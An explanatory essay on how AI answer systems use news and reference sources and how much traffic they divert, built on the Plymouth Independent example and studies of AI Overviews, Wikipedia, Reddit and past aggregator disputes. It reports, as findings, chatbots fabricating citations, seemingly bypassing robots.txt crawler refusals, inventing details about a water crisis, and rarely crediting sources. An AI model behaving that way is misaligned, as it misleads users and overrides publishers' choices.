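# How AI assistants can inform users without replacing the sources they rely on

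## How AI answer systems use sources and what sources get in return

An AI answer system is a chatbot, assistant or search feature that answers questions in prose instead of listing links as older search engines did. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google has shown above its links by default in the United States since May 2024. Most of what these systems tell users comes from other people's work, such as news articles, encyclopedia entries, charities' health pages and forum threads. These pages and the people who write them are the systems' sources. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, describe a shift in the role of intermediaries, which used to help people find a publisher's page and can now satisfy part of their demand before they get there. Publishers, AI companies, economists and lawyers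 disagree about whether designers should do anything about this shift.

### One question and one reporter

On February 23, 2026, a blizzard hit Plymouth, a coastal town in Massachusetts. Mullins and Jolicoeur (2026) reported in *Plymouth was hit hard by Monday's blizzard*, a segment for the public radio station WBUR, that almost 80% of the town had no power at the storm's height. Suppose a resident later wants to know what the storm cost the town. The answer is $2.5 million, a figure the town manager gave to the Select Board, the town's elected executive, in March. Thys (2026) reported it for the Plymouth Independent, a small nonprofit news site, and no other outlet seems to have carried it.

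A search engine has already copied the article with a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, and added its words to an index. It matches the resident's query against the index and shows a headline, a snippet of a line or two, and a link. If the snippet contains the figure, the resident may stop there. Otherwise the resident opens the article and also learns that the town lost a police cruiser in the storm, that the whole winter's snow removal came to $4.4 million against a budget of $1.4 million, and that the state typically takes one to two years to reimburse a town. The page also has a tip box, with buttons from $5 to $50, and a thank-you to sponsors below the text.

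If the resident put the same question to an AI answer system with web access, a typical reply (invented here for illustration) would be a sentence or two with the figure, perhaps the town manager's name, and a small link. The resident would have what they wanted without seeing the tip box.

Plymouth is an unusually clear case of dependence on one reporter. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports on 30,000 prompts about 100 British towns and cities, which the firm Searchable ran through five AI answer systems. Police force websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime, and the systems often didn't use local newspapers at all. Searchable sells services to companies that want to show up in AI answers, so it has an interest in the subject, but the pattern is plausible. If Plymouth had posted minutes that included the $2.5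 million, a system could have used those instead of the article. Systems depend on one reporter when nobody else has recorded the information. A person interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review gave the example of a newspaper in Paducah, Kentucky, which is "the only game in town" for questions about a four-county area if it is the only newspaper there.

### Training and grounding

Content gets into an answer by two routes, and they leave the source in very different positions.

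Before a model answers any questions, its developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) from the words before it. After every batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words slightly more probable. Once training ends, the developer keeps the parameters and no longer needs the documents. The model will often state a fact correctly if many pages repeated it, but the parameters don't record which page supplied it. Developers also rarely publish full details of their training text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it hard for writers to find out whether a model was trained on their work.

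Grounding, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, happens separately for each question. The system turns the question into search queries, runs them against a web index, fetches the best matches and adds their text to the prompt alongside the user's question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Because the system has the addresses of the pages it fetched, it can link to them.

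A model whose training ended before March 2026 must rely on grounding to answer the Plymouth question, as it must for any fresh news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 factual questions over two weeks in February 2026. Every question came from BBC reporting of the same day, so the events could not have been in any model's training data. The best systems still got about 95% right when the questions were multiple-choice.

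*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), an audit at McGill University, tested what models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI knew about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. For stories from before a model's training cutoff, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge. For later stories, only 11% of responses from the companies' cheaper models and 7% from their flagships were accurate, which is good evidence that the knowledge came from training. Of the responses that showed knowledge, 92% credited no source. Bridgman and Owen caution that wire services or Wikipedia may have covered the same events, and that a model's behaviour cannot show which source supplied the knowledge. They also tested only stories from national outlets, and models would presumably know much less about a story that one small site ran once.

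Models sometimes answered even when they lacked a source. A burst main caused a water crisis in Calgary in June 2024, a month after the training of OpenAI's cheaper model had ended. When the auditors asked about the crisis, the model described flash floods and overwhelmed storm drains.

The auditors then turned on web search and asked about 140 articles from February 2026. Responses to a plain question linked to at least one Canadian news site 52% of the time, but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. Web search therefore makes credit possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools and, according to Columbia Journalism Review, found fabricated links as well as citations that led to syndicated or copied versions of an article, where a click doesn't benefit the newsroom that paid for the reporting.

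### Crawlers and robots.txt

Both routes begin with a crawler. A site's owner can use robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site, to list crawlers by name and the paths they are asked to avoid. A crawler can ignore the file and still get the page, and the Tow Center's testers found several chatbots that seemed to bypass such requests. One company may run separate programs to gather training text, build a search index, and fetch a page when a user asks about it. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website's logs, counts ChatGPT's user-triggered fetches separately from its index crawls, and both separately from visits by people who click a link. An owner who wants links from AI answers but no part in training has to know which crawler is which, refuse the training crawler, and admit the others. Google makes this harder because its main crawler serves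 both ordinary search and AI products. Larger sites are more likely to refuse AI crawlers. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) reports that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict them, compared with about 10% of the top million.

### What a visit is worth

For most of the web's history, few site owners had reason to refuse search engines, which copied their pages but sent readers back. No contract or technical standard set out these terms. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for doing so, traces the arrangement to three habits: servers give a page to whoever requests it, robots.txt lets owners object, and search engines link to the pages they crawl, which brings those pages visitors. Crawling for training inherently breaks this arrangement, because there is no reader to send back. According to figures cited in *terms.txt* from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for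 many websites, training accounted for 79% of AI crawler requests in July 2025, up from 72% a year earlier, while search fell from 26% to 17%. Grounding answers in retrieved pages could in principle preserve the exchange, if users followed the links.

CNN Newsource's *News in the Age of AI Search* (2026), a guide for local newsrooms, describes the old business model as a chain in which discovery led to clicks, clicks to a larger audience, and the audience to money. Advertising is the most direct source of that money. Advertisers pay for views or clicks, so revenue falls roughly in step with visits. Subscriptions also depend on visits, since most subscribers started as visitors, but the link is looser because few visitors ever pay.

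The Plymouth Independent has no subscriptions and relies on gifts, grants and sponsors. Its editor, Pothier, reported nearly 800,000 site visits in 2024, a paid staff of three, and donations from only 10% of readers. In an appeal, the Plymouth Independent said that more than 20,500 people had signed up for its free daily email and fewer than 10% of them had given anything. Someone who wants one figure about one storm is probably not a donor, so the newsroom may lose little if that person doesn't visit the site. But readers who never see the site are unlikely to start giving.

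Some returns involve no money at first. Wikipedia and question-and-answer forums find new volunteers among their readers, some of whom notice a mistake, fix it and stay. Writers can see from visit counts that people are reading their work, and can show those counts to grant-makers. Reputation also matters, because a reader who remembers where a story came from may go there directly next time, or call the newsroom with a tip. A link does little for a source's reputation if the answer doesn't name the source. In the McGill audit, between 1% and 16% of responses to ordinary questions named the outlet that had published the article, depending on the model.

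### What "replace" can mean

Economists call an answer a substitute when it replaces a visit or purchase that the source would otherwise have had, and a complement when it brings the source readers it would not otherwise have had. The same answer can be both, for different people. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) adds that the sites users go on to visit may not be the ones that supplied the answer. A system could therefore send many people to other websites without sending any to the sources it used.

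Publishers say that AI Overviews substitute for their pages, while Google says they complement them. In a statement in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), the company said it sends billions of clicks to websites every day, and that clicks from AI Overviews are of "higher quality" because readers stay longer. Both claims could be true of different sites. But neither is much use until it is clear what the answer is supposed to have replaced, and people in this debate use "replace" to mean three different things.

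**Fewer visits.** The resident reads the figure and doesn't open the article. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic by about 5%. How much this harms a source depends on what it wanted from the visit. A police force that publishes crime figures achieves its aim if the public learns them by any route. *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) reports that Google's summaries of health questions have reduced visits to some charities' websites. A charity may be glad that the advice is spreading but still need the visitors, some of whom would have donated or asked for help.

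**Copied expression** occurs when an answer reproduces the source's wording, or something close to it. Copyright law mostly governs this. It protects the way a writer puts a fact but not the fact itself, though courts also have a wider notion of substitution that looks at the market for the work. An answer that gives Plymouth's $2.5 million in a new sentence copies nothing that Thys could own, but it may still save the reader a visit to the article. In the McGill audit's test with ordinary questions, 1.6% of responses reproduced an article verbatim and 7.9% paraphrased it closely, while 56.8% covered some of its distinctive reporting in other words. A language model did much of that coding, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but the gap is wide.

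The travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell 90% following the introduction of AI Overviews, according to Michigan Public. A source can also stay open but cover less, for example by not sending a reporter to that week's Select Board meeting. Lost visits may lead to either outcome, but they don't have to. The Michigan Public report describes publications with steady subscription income as better insulated than sites that depend on traffic alone.

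### The design question

If a system has fetched Thys's article and could answer the resident completely, its designers can let it do so. They can also have the answer give the resident a reason to visit the source, for instance by naming the Plymouth Independent prominently or mentioning that the article breaks down the winter's bill. Or they can keep the complete answer and compensate the source in some other way.

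One position is that an assistant owes its user the best answer it can give. On this view, a system that withholds the number the resident asked for in order to generate a click uses the resident's time for someone else's benefit. Users value the convenience. "Why click on a bunch of sources if you can just get a summary?" asked Klaudia Jaźwińska, who studies AI and the news industry at Columbia University, in a broadcast carried by the public radio station WVIK (2025). Jaźwińska worries about the effect on publishers, and had installed a browser extension to hide AI Overviews because she found them so tempting.

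The other starting position is that an assistant that takes traffic from its sources will later fail its users. *When Search Eats the Web* builds an economic model on the premise that traffic pays for content, so an answer system that keeps the traffic depletes the supply. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the same loop in words. Writers who lose their readers cut quality or give up, which leaves the systems short of pages to fetch and, possibly, of good training text. If Plymouth lost the Independent, a grounded system would have to answer from whatever local sources remained. The town's website might carry the minutes. The town also has a community page with almost 90,000 members, which the Independent's editor described in Nieman Reports' *Meet the Plymouth Independent* as essentially a collection of rumors.

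OpenAI has taken something from both positions. In early 2026 its head of economic policy, Cohen, wrote in *A Different Path on Local News* that AI and news are complementary and that both sides benefit. Cohen reported that ChatGPT received about a million prompts a week for local news, and that the share about weather, disasters and school closures more than quadrupled as a winter storm arrived that January. But Cohen added that the chatbot is useful for this only as long as reporters keep covering the places people ask about. Cohen also noted that almost 40% of American local newspapers had vanished over two decades, a decline that mostly came before AI answer systems and that they can't have caused.

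Both positions put the user first, but they differ over whether to consider only the question a user asks today or also the questions they will ask next year. Considering next year's questions changes the design only if complete answers reduce visits, the source loses money or staff as a result, it then publishes less, and no other page fills the gap. Even then, a company acting alone has a weak reason to give less complete answers. It alone would bear the disadvantage of being less convenient to use, while every rival that fetches pages from Plymouth would share the benefit of keeping the reporter in the room.

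## Measuring how many visits an answer replaces

Researchers can't observe visits that didn't happen, so to count the visits an answer replaced, they need to know what the same people would have done with the same questions if the answer hadn't been there. The Plymouth resident who gets the storm's cost from an AI Overview might otherwise have opened the article, or might have stopped at the snippet.

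The easiest comparison, between click rates on search pages with and without an AI Overview, doesn't measure how many visits the overviews replace, because the two sets of pages answer different queries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. But Google produced an overview for 60% of searches that began with a question word and for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "what did the blizzard cost Plymouth" wants a fact, while someone who types "plymouth independent" wants a website and will probably click through to it whatever Google puts above the link. The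 click rates might therefore have differed even without overviews.

Pew's researchers later tried to allow for this. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression that controlled for each query's length and grammar and each person's general tendency to click. Even when no overview appeared, queries that began with a question word had about 14% lower odds of a click, so the worry about unlike queries was justified. The baseline odds of a click were still about half as high when an overview appeared, though the gap narrowed as queries got longer. But length and grammar are crude stand-ins for what a person wants, and the researchers say their data can't establish cause.

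The 8% and 15% are probably also too low as absolute rates. The researchers didn't have the results pages the panel saw, so they reran the searches in April and counted a click only if the next address matched a link on the new page.

### Hiding the overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by controlling who saw the overviews. They built a Chrome extension that could alter a Google results page as it loaded, and recruited 1,065 American desktop users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned these users to three groups. The first group, of 396 people, used normal Google. For the second, of 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the third, of 295, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface.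 Each person took part for up to two weeks between January 7 and February 10, 2026.

In the first two groups, over 95% of people either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. This matters because people who know that a researcher removed something may behave differently.

The extension also detected when Google would have shown an overview to someone who couldn't see it. This let Agarwal and Sen compare people who saw an overview with people who didn't, using only queries that triggered one. They counted organic clicks, meaning clicks on unpaid links to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including inside the overview. The estimates therefore already include the visits that overviews bring. A zero-click search is one with no organic click. The paper first came out in April 2026, and the marketing news site PPC Land reported in detail on the revised version released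 in June.

| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Searches observed (first two groups) | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Searches that triggered an overview | 42% | 41% |
| Organic clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in organic clicks due to the overview | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
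| Zero-click searches, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |

The revision changed very little. (The percentage falls are based on unrounded numbers.) The extension hid nothing on queries that triggered no overview, and the two groups clicked at similar rates on those queries, 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April version. If the extension had altered people's behaviour in some other way, a difference should have appeared there.

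These numbers also provide a check on Pew's simpler comparison. Among people with normal Google, queries with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and queries without one averaged 0.63. That gap of 0.25 is close to the experiment's 0.23. It took an experiment that hid the overviews to show that comparing unlike queries would have given roughly the right answer for clicks here, but would have overstated the rise in zero-click searches (22 percentage points instead of 18).

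The 38% drop applies only to searches where an overview appears. In the April version, about 420 of every 1,000 searches triggered one. Each of those lost 0.61 − 0.38 = 0.23 clicks on average, or about 97 clicks in total. Without overviews, the 1,000 searches would have produced about 620 organic clicks, so the loss across all searches is about 16%. Comparing the two groups' averages over every search, 0.52 clicks against 0.64, gives 19%, because that comparison also includes the small difference on queries without overviews. With the June figures, the loss is slightly larger, about 103 clicks per 1,000 searches. If Google shows overviews on more searches, the total loss will rise even if the effect of each overview stays the same.

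Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Clicks per search fell there from 0.60 to 0.32, or by 47%, and clicks on the first ordinary result roughly halved, from 0.23 to 0.12. Overviews lower down made no difference (0.69 and 0.68). However, Google chose the positions, and it may put overviews lower for queries where people were going to click anyway. An experiment would have to randomise the position to test whether moving overviews down would restore the lost visits.

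The June version also separated queries by type. According to PPC Land, informational queries made up 71% of searches, and hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per informational search. The effects on searches for a particular site, or for something to buy or do, weren't distinguishable from zero, but those searches were far fewer and the estimates are noisier.

### What users got in return

Fewer visits may be justified if an overview saves people time. At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5 on each question. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without measurably improving users' experience.

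The first half of that conclusion is much better supported than the second. Participants were rating Google as a whole, and most of those who had lost the overviews hadn't noticed. Someone who saves ten seconds on each of forty searches has gained something, but may not remember it when rating Google on a five-point scale. The survey is decent evidence that people wouldn't badly miss overviews, but it doesn't show that overviews are useless, or whether people ended up with correct answers.

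The AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people with normal Google, and 70% of its searches ended without a click, compared with 60%. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, so clicks after follow-up questions were credited to the first question, which if anything inflates AI Mode's click rate. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found another one that forced Google back to plain web results. Those who stayed are no longer a random sample, so Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory. Even the people who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the normal group did. They had to use a chatbot for every search, presumably including those where they only wanted a login page, so their ratings are weak evidence of how satisfied people are when they choose a chatbot for a question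 that suits it.

### Wikipedia and the 15% figure

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could not control who saw an overview, so they relied on the order in which Google launched the feature. All American users had it from May 2024, but Google only began bringing it to the European Union in March 2025. For the rest of 2024, readers of English Wikipedia therefore had much more exposure to overviews than readers of the German or French editions. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they match about 500,000 English articles with German articles on the same subjects, and about 531,000 with French ones. They then compare how monthly visits from search engines changed in each language, a method called difference-in-differences. A film or an election will draw more readers in both languages at once, so any extra fall in English is probably due to something that affected only English. English search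 visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French.

The fall doesn't appear if the launch date is moved back to March 2024, two months before Google's full launch, which is reassuring. The choice of comparison language matters more. English visits had been rising relative to French before May, and if that trend would have continued, the loss relative to French is closer to 10% or 11%. A separate comparison in the appendix uses Japanese articles and stops in July 2024, before overviews reached Japan. Average monthly visits to the English articles fell from 5,836 to 4,947, while visits to the Japanese ones rose from 926 to 941. That is a relative fall of between 16% and 17%, about three times the headline estimates. This comparison covers fewer months, but a gap that size is a good reason not to treat 5% as a precise number.

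Later work, including *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), still repeats a figure of about 15% from the February 2026 version of the same paper. The February version covered all page views, not just visits from search, and compared about 52,000 English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions. More importantly, it compared losses in numbers of views instead of percentages.

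English articles averaged 1,458 views a day before Google began testing overviews and 1,216 afterwards, a loss of 242. Articles in the other languages went from about 153 to about 133, a loss of roughly 21. The difference between those losses is about 221 views a day, or 15% of 1,458. But articles averaging 153 views a day couldn't have lost 242, so percentages give a fairer comparison. English views fell by 16.6% and the others by about 13.5%, so most of the English percentage decline also occurred in languages that didn't have overviews yet. In a model of proportional changes, the estimated effect is only 3.5%, which the February version also reported as a robustness check.

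Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had a reason to count views, since advertising revenue depends on them. But their method assumes that if Google had never launched overviews, an English article would have lost the same 21 views a day as a Hindi or Portuguese one. That's hard to believe, because the English article started with nearly ten times the audience. The October version uses proportional changes, counts only visits from search, and covers about ten times as many articles.

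The two estimates still differ, at 5% for Wikipedia and 38% in the experiment. The experiment measured what happens to a search when an overview appears. The Wikipedia estimate averages over all visits from search to the English edition, including visits from countries that didn't have overviews yet, from other search engines, and from Google searches that didn't trigger one. If an overview cuts clicks to Wikipedia by 38% whenever it appears, the average loss would be 5.45% with overviews on about one in seven of the searches that would otherwise have led there. That share seems plausible for 2024, given that Pew Research Center found overviews on 18% of American searches the following March. So the two results are compatible, though this doesn't confirm either of them. Wikipedia is also an unusual site. Its articles are full of facts that an overview can restate, but it is among the sites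 that overviews cite most, and some people will follow those links.

### A site that may have gained

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its regular search results but doesn't let AI Overviews cite them, while other communities can appear in both. They followed 70,683 ordinary communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, and compared the two groups before and after August 15, 2024, when Google extended overviews to six more countries. After that date, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Small and medium-sized communities gained the most in proportion to their size, perhaps because overviews pointed people to communities they wouldn't have found otherwise.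 Some earlier studies of news aggregators also found gains of this kind.

Their explanation is that an overview can replace a fact but not a discussion. Someone can learn the capital of France from an overview, but a person who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still want to read the thread and join in. They had a language model sort the communities by whether most of the value came from reading posts alone or from the discussion. The discussion communities gained about 17.6 comments a day each, and the fact-based ones about 7.7. This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because a comparison of comment numbers would favour discussion communities if they were bigger to begin with. The fact-based communities also gained, when they should have lost activity if overviews were replacing their content. The timing of a later change fits the explanation better. After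 Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, letting people ask follow-up questions on the search page, the discussion communities' gain shrank to fewer than 5 comments a day.

There are bigger reasons to be careful with the Reddit result. It measures comments rather than visits, and a community can lose readers who never commented while its regulars comment more. The adult communities are also an odd comparison group. About a quarter of the estimated effect comes from a fall in their comments, from 32 a day to 29, rather than from growth elsewhere. Anything else that drew people to ordinary communities but not adult ones after August 2024 would look like an effect of overviews. Zhang and colleagues checked three earlier events, including Reddit's content licensing deal with Google, and none produced a similar rise. Even so, the result for comments would no longer be statistically significant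 if other causes made the two groups diverge by more than 30% of their largest divergence before the launch. For the Wikipedia estimates, that threshold is 35% to 40%. The experiment doesn't depend on an assumption about such divergence, so its finding of a loss is firmer than the finding that Reddit gained.

### Google's reply

Reid (2025), writing as head of Google Search in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, said that total organic clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" year over year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks". Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* quotes the definition of quality clicks as those after which the user doesn't quickly go back. 9to5Google noted that the company provided no specific internal figures. In a later interview covered in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes,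 query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that AI overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves, and that they lead people to search more.

The experiment can test the claim about bounce clicks. If overviews mostly removed very short visits, people who couldn't see overviews should have made more of these visits. In the June version, Agarwal and Sen measured how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything there, and how long they stayed. They report no difference on any of these measures. Time on a page is hard to measure well, but the other two measures are close to Google's definition of quality.

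People with normal Google made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, and people without overviews made about 5 fewer. The difference is well within chance, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a considerable increase, so the count doesn't refute Google's claim that people search more with overviews. Total clicks per person are a better test because they include clicks from any extra searching that overviews prompted. On queries that triggered an overview, people who saw it made about 16 organic clicks over the two weeks and people who didn't made 7 to 8 more, so extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks.

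The claim of a stable total could still be true if the number of searches grew enough to offset the fall in clicks per search. But the comparison is a poor test of overviews, because Americans already had them in August 2024, a year before Reid's post. A stable total could also include large losses at some sites and gains at others. Google could settle the matter by hiding overviews from a random sample of its users and publishing the difference in clicks.

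Google has less to lose from overviews than publishers do. Clicks on sponsored links, which advertisers pay for, averaged 0.02 per search with or without the overview. These clicks are so rare that the experiment could have missed a small change, but the result fits Reid's statement, reported by Search Engine Land, that advertising revenue with AI Overviews has been "relatively stable".

### What nobody has measured yet

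The experiment covered only desktop computers. The loss could well be larger on phones, where an overview takes up more of the screen and, as Chapekis and colleagues point out, may show no sources until the user taps to see more.

Stand-alone chatbots are harder to study because they have no ordinary results page beneath the answer for comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe two studies of people who started using chatbots. Padilla and colleagues (2025) found that these people made about 20% fewer searches, and that the fall in browsing mostly affected smaller websites. Gholami and colleagues (2026) found that adopters visited more websites. Both findings could be true, since people can visit more sites while visiting each one less often. Neither study could randomly assign people to use chatbots.

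Two weeks is also too short to change a habit. The people who lost their overviews in January 2026 had been using Google with them for well over a year, and may already have stopped expecting to click. Over a longer period, people might give up on links or learn to ask questions they would never have typed into a search box. The Wikipedia data don't capture these long-term changes either, because they end in December 2024, when overviews were newer and rarer.

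Finally, the experiment counted clicks to any outside website and didn't measure whether the lost clicks would have gone to the pages that supplied the answer. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, so a source can't count on a citation to bring back the readers it loses. Only about 5% of the overviews in Pew Research Center's data linked to a news site. We therefore can't infer much about a newsroom with three paid staff from an average across the whole web, and no one has run the experiment on questions that only one local reporter can answer.

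## What disputes over news aggregators and snippets showed

For years before AI Overviews existed, publishers and Google argued about visits lost to news aggregators, which list headlines, snippets and links from many outlets. The best-known aggregator is Google News, launched in 2002. Several of these disputes ended with news suddenly disappearing from an aggregator. Economists could then see whether readers went to the publishers instead, and they found that people mostly just read less news.

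An aggregator, like an AI answer, can replace the original article for some readers and lead others to it. Someone who reads in a headline that the blizzard cost Plymouth $2.5 million may stop there, while someone who had never heard of the Plymouth Independent may see the headline and open the article. Economists who study aggregators call these the substitution effect and the market expansion effect. They can't tell from theory which is larger, because that depends on how many readers of each kind there are.

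### The Associated Press leaves Google News

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency owned by American newspapers and broadcasters. In 2009 Google had a licence to host AP stories on its own site for 30 days each. With the licence about to expire and no new deal in place, Google stopped adding AP stories on December 23, 2009, for about seven weeks. *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) uses Yahoo! News readers as a comparison group, because Yahoo! News carried AP stories throughout. The paper examines which sites people visited immediately after leaving each aggregator.

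When people could no longer read AP stories on Google, the odds that they went on to an American news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28% relative to Yahoo's readers. Most of the drop came from sites with local news and from national sites with a reputation for quality. Google News kept its own audience. This suggests that aggregators didn't mainly replace newspapers, because if they had, these readers should have gone to newspapers more often.

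This is surprising because Google had been hosting whole AP stories, not just snippets. These were typically shorter versions of what member newspapers ran, so someone who read an AP story about Michigan's depressed economy on Google could still go to the Detroit News for more. But when Google removed an AP story, readers lost both the text and the prompt to look further. We don't know what would have happened if Google had kept the headline and removed only the text, which would be the more useful comparison for AI answers.

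There is also some reason to doubt the size of the effect. By October 2010 Google had all its AP stories back, and the odds of going on to a news site were 96% higher than in January. Undoing a 28% fall takes a rise of only 39%, so something else had probably changed in the meantime. The 28% figure measures only where people went straight after an aggregator, not what newspapers lost in total.

### Spain without Google News

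Spain passed a law in 2014 that required aggregators to pay publishers for links with excerpts. Publishers couldn't waive the fee. Calzada and Gil (2016) explain in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* that a voluntary fee would have let some publishers make their own deals with Google and put their rivals at a disadvantage. Google said its news service carried no advertising and would be unprofitable under the law, and closed the Spanish edition on December 16, 2014.

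Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, studied the desktop browsing records of Spaniards who used Microsoft products. To estimate how much Google News users would have read without the service, they paired 2,317 of them with non-users who read similar amounts and kinds of news after January 7, 2015, when Google News was closed in Spain. They took this similarity as a sign that both people in a pair had the same tastes, so any difference in their reading before the closure was probably due to Google News. The method assumes that using the service hadn't permanently changed anyone's habits.

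Before the closure, the Google News users viewed about 20% more news pages than their counterparts. Some of those were pages of Google News itself, but even without them the difference was about 10%. They also spent 17% more time on publishers' pages, so they weren't just opening articles and leaving. The effect varied with the size of the outlet and the type of page:

| Page views with Google News, compared with none | All pages | Articles | Home and section pages |
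|---|---|---|---|
| All publishers | +10% | +29% | −9% |
| 20 largest publishers | +2% (not significant) | +20% | −14% |
| Smaller publishers | +26% | +45% | +5% (not significant) |

(The paper reports differences in logarithms, which understate large gains. The 45% is closer to 56% in ordinary terms.)

The largest publishers therefore had about as many page views with Google News as without it, but more of them were on articles and fewer on home pages. This shift was bad for them because home pages brought in a large share of advertising revenue. It may help explain why some of the biggest Spanish publishers supported the fee while an association of magazine and periodical publishers opposed it.

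After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read less breaking news, less hard news, and fewer stories of the kinds their favourite outlets covered thinly. For most readers, a story reported only by the Plymouth Independent would belong to that last group. But Athey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the smaller Spanish outlets were doing their own reporting or rewriting other people's. If they were rewriting, Google News may have taken readers away from the original reporters.

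*Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* gives another reason not to assume that small outlets always gain. It argues that the usual case for platforms helping small firms applies mostly to marketplaces, which match buyers with products, whereas outlets on news platforms compete for attention.

Calzada and Gil compared visits to Spanish and French news sites before and after the closure. Their 2016 draft estimated that the Spanish sites lost 11% of their visits. The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* gives a range of 8% to 14%. It reports larger losses at outlets with fewer visits and some evidence that advertising revenue also fell.

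Athey and colleagues describe the draft's 11% as almost identical to their own 10%, but their figure is the loss among people who used Google News, while the draft's is the loss across all visitors. Unless nearly every reader used Google News, a 10% loss among its users should have produced a much smaller loss overall.

The French comparison may account for some of the gap. French news sites had a surge of readers in January 2015, after the terrorist attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Calzada and Gil allowed for the week of the attack in some of their estimates, but if French readers stayed interested for longer, the comparison would overstate Spain's losses. In the draft, direct visits to sites fell by 14%, slightly more than the 12% fall in visits from search engines. Calzada and Gil suggest that aggregators remind people that an outlet exists, and so lead them to visit it directly later.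 That may be right, but a general decline in Spanish readership relative to French would produce the same pattern. The evidence that Spanish outlets lost visits is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many they lost.

In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying publishers under the Online News Act. As in Spain, links and previews disappeared together, so the Canadian case can show what links are worth but not how long a preview should be. It is also less comparable to AI answers, because people on Facebook mostly come across news while doing something else, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question are looking for something.

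### Headlines without snippets in Germany

Germany's dispute was about snippets. A 2013 law, a forerunner of the later EU-wide right, let publishers charge search engines for using their material. It exempted what the country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2015), described as individual words or tiny text fragments. In 2014 VG Media, a consortium of about 200 publishers, took legal action against Google for payment. Its members included Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers Bild and Die Welt. Google responded that it would stop showing snippets and pictures from these publishers' articles unless they let it use the material for free. From October 23, it showed only a headline and a link for those that refused. Axel Springer gave in on November 5 and allowed Google to use its material for free.

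Axel Springer said that clicks from Google search had fallen by 40% in those two weeks, and clicks from Google News by 80%, according to Firstpost's *Germany's top news publisher Axel Springer bows to Google*. Calzada and Gil estimated in their published paper that total visits to its outlets fell by 8%. The figures are compatible, because search engines supplied about 26% of visits to the German outlets in their draft, so a 40% loss of search clicks would reduce total visits by about 10%. As a group, the outlets that had refused showed no significant loss in Calzada and Gil's analysis.

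Axel Springer lost its snippets while its competitors kept theirs, so its drop in visits doesn't show that snippets bring in readers for newspapers as a whole. Someone choosing between several reports of the same event saw a bare headline from Die Welt next to a headline, text and picture from another newspaper. Axel Springer may have lost visits because its links looked worse than the others, and Calzada and Gil say their data can't separate this from a fall in readership across the whole market. If every newspaper had lost its snippets at once, clicks might even have gone up.

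### How much to show

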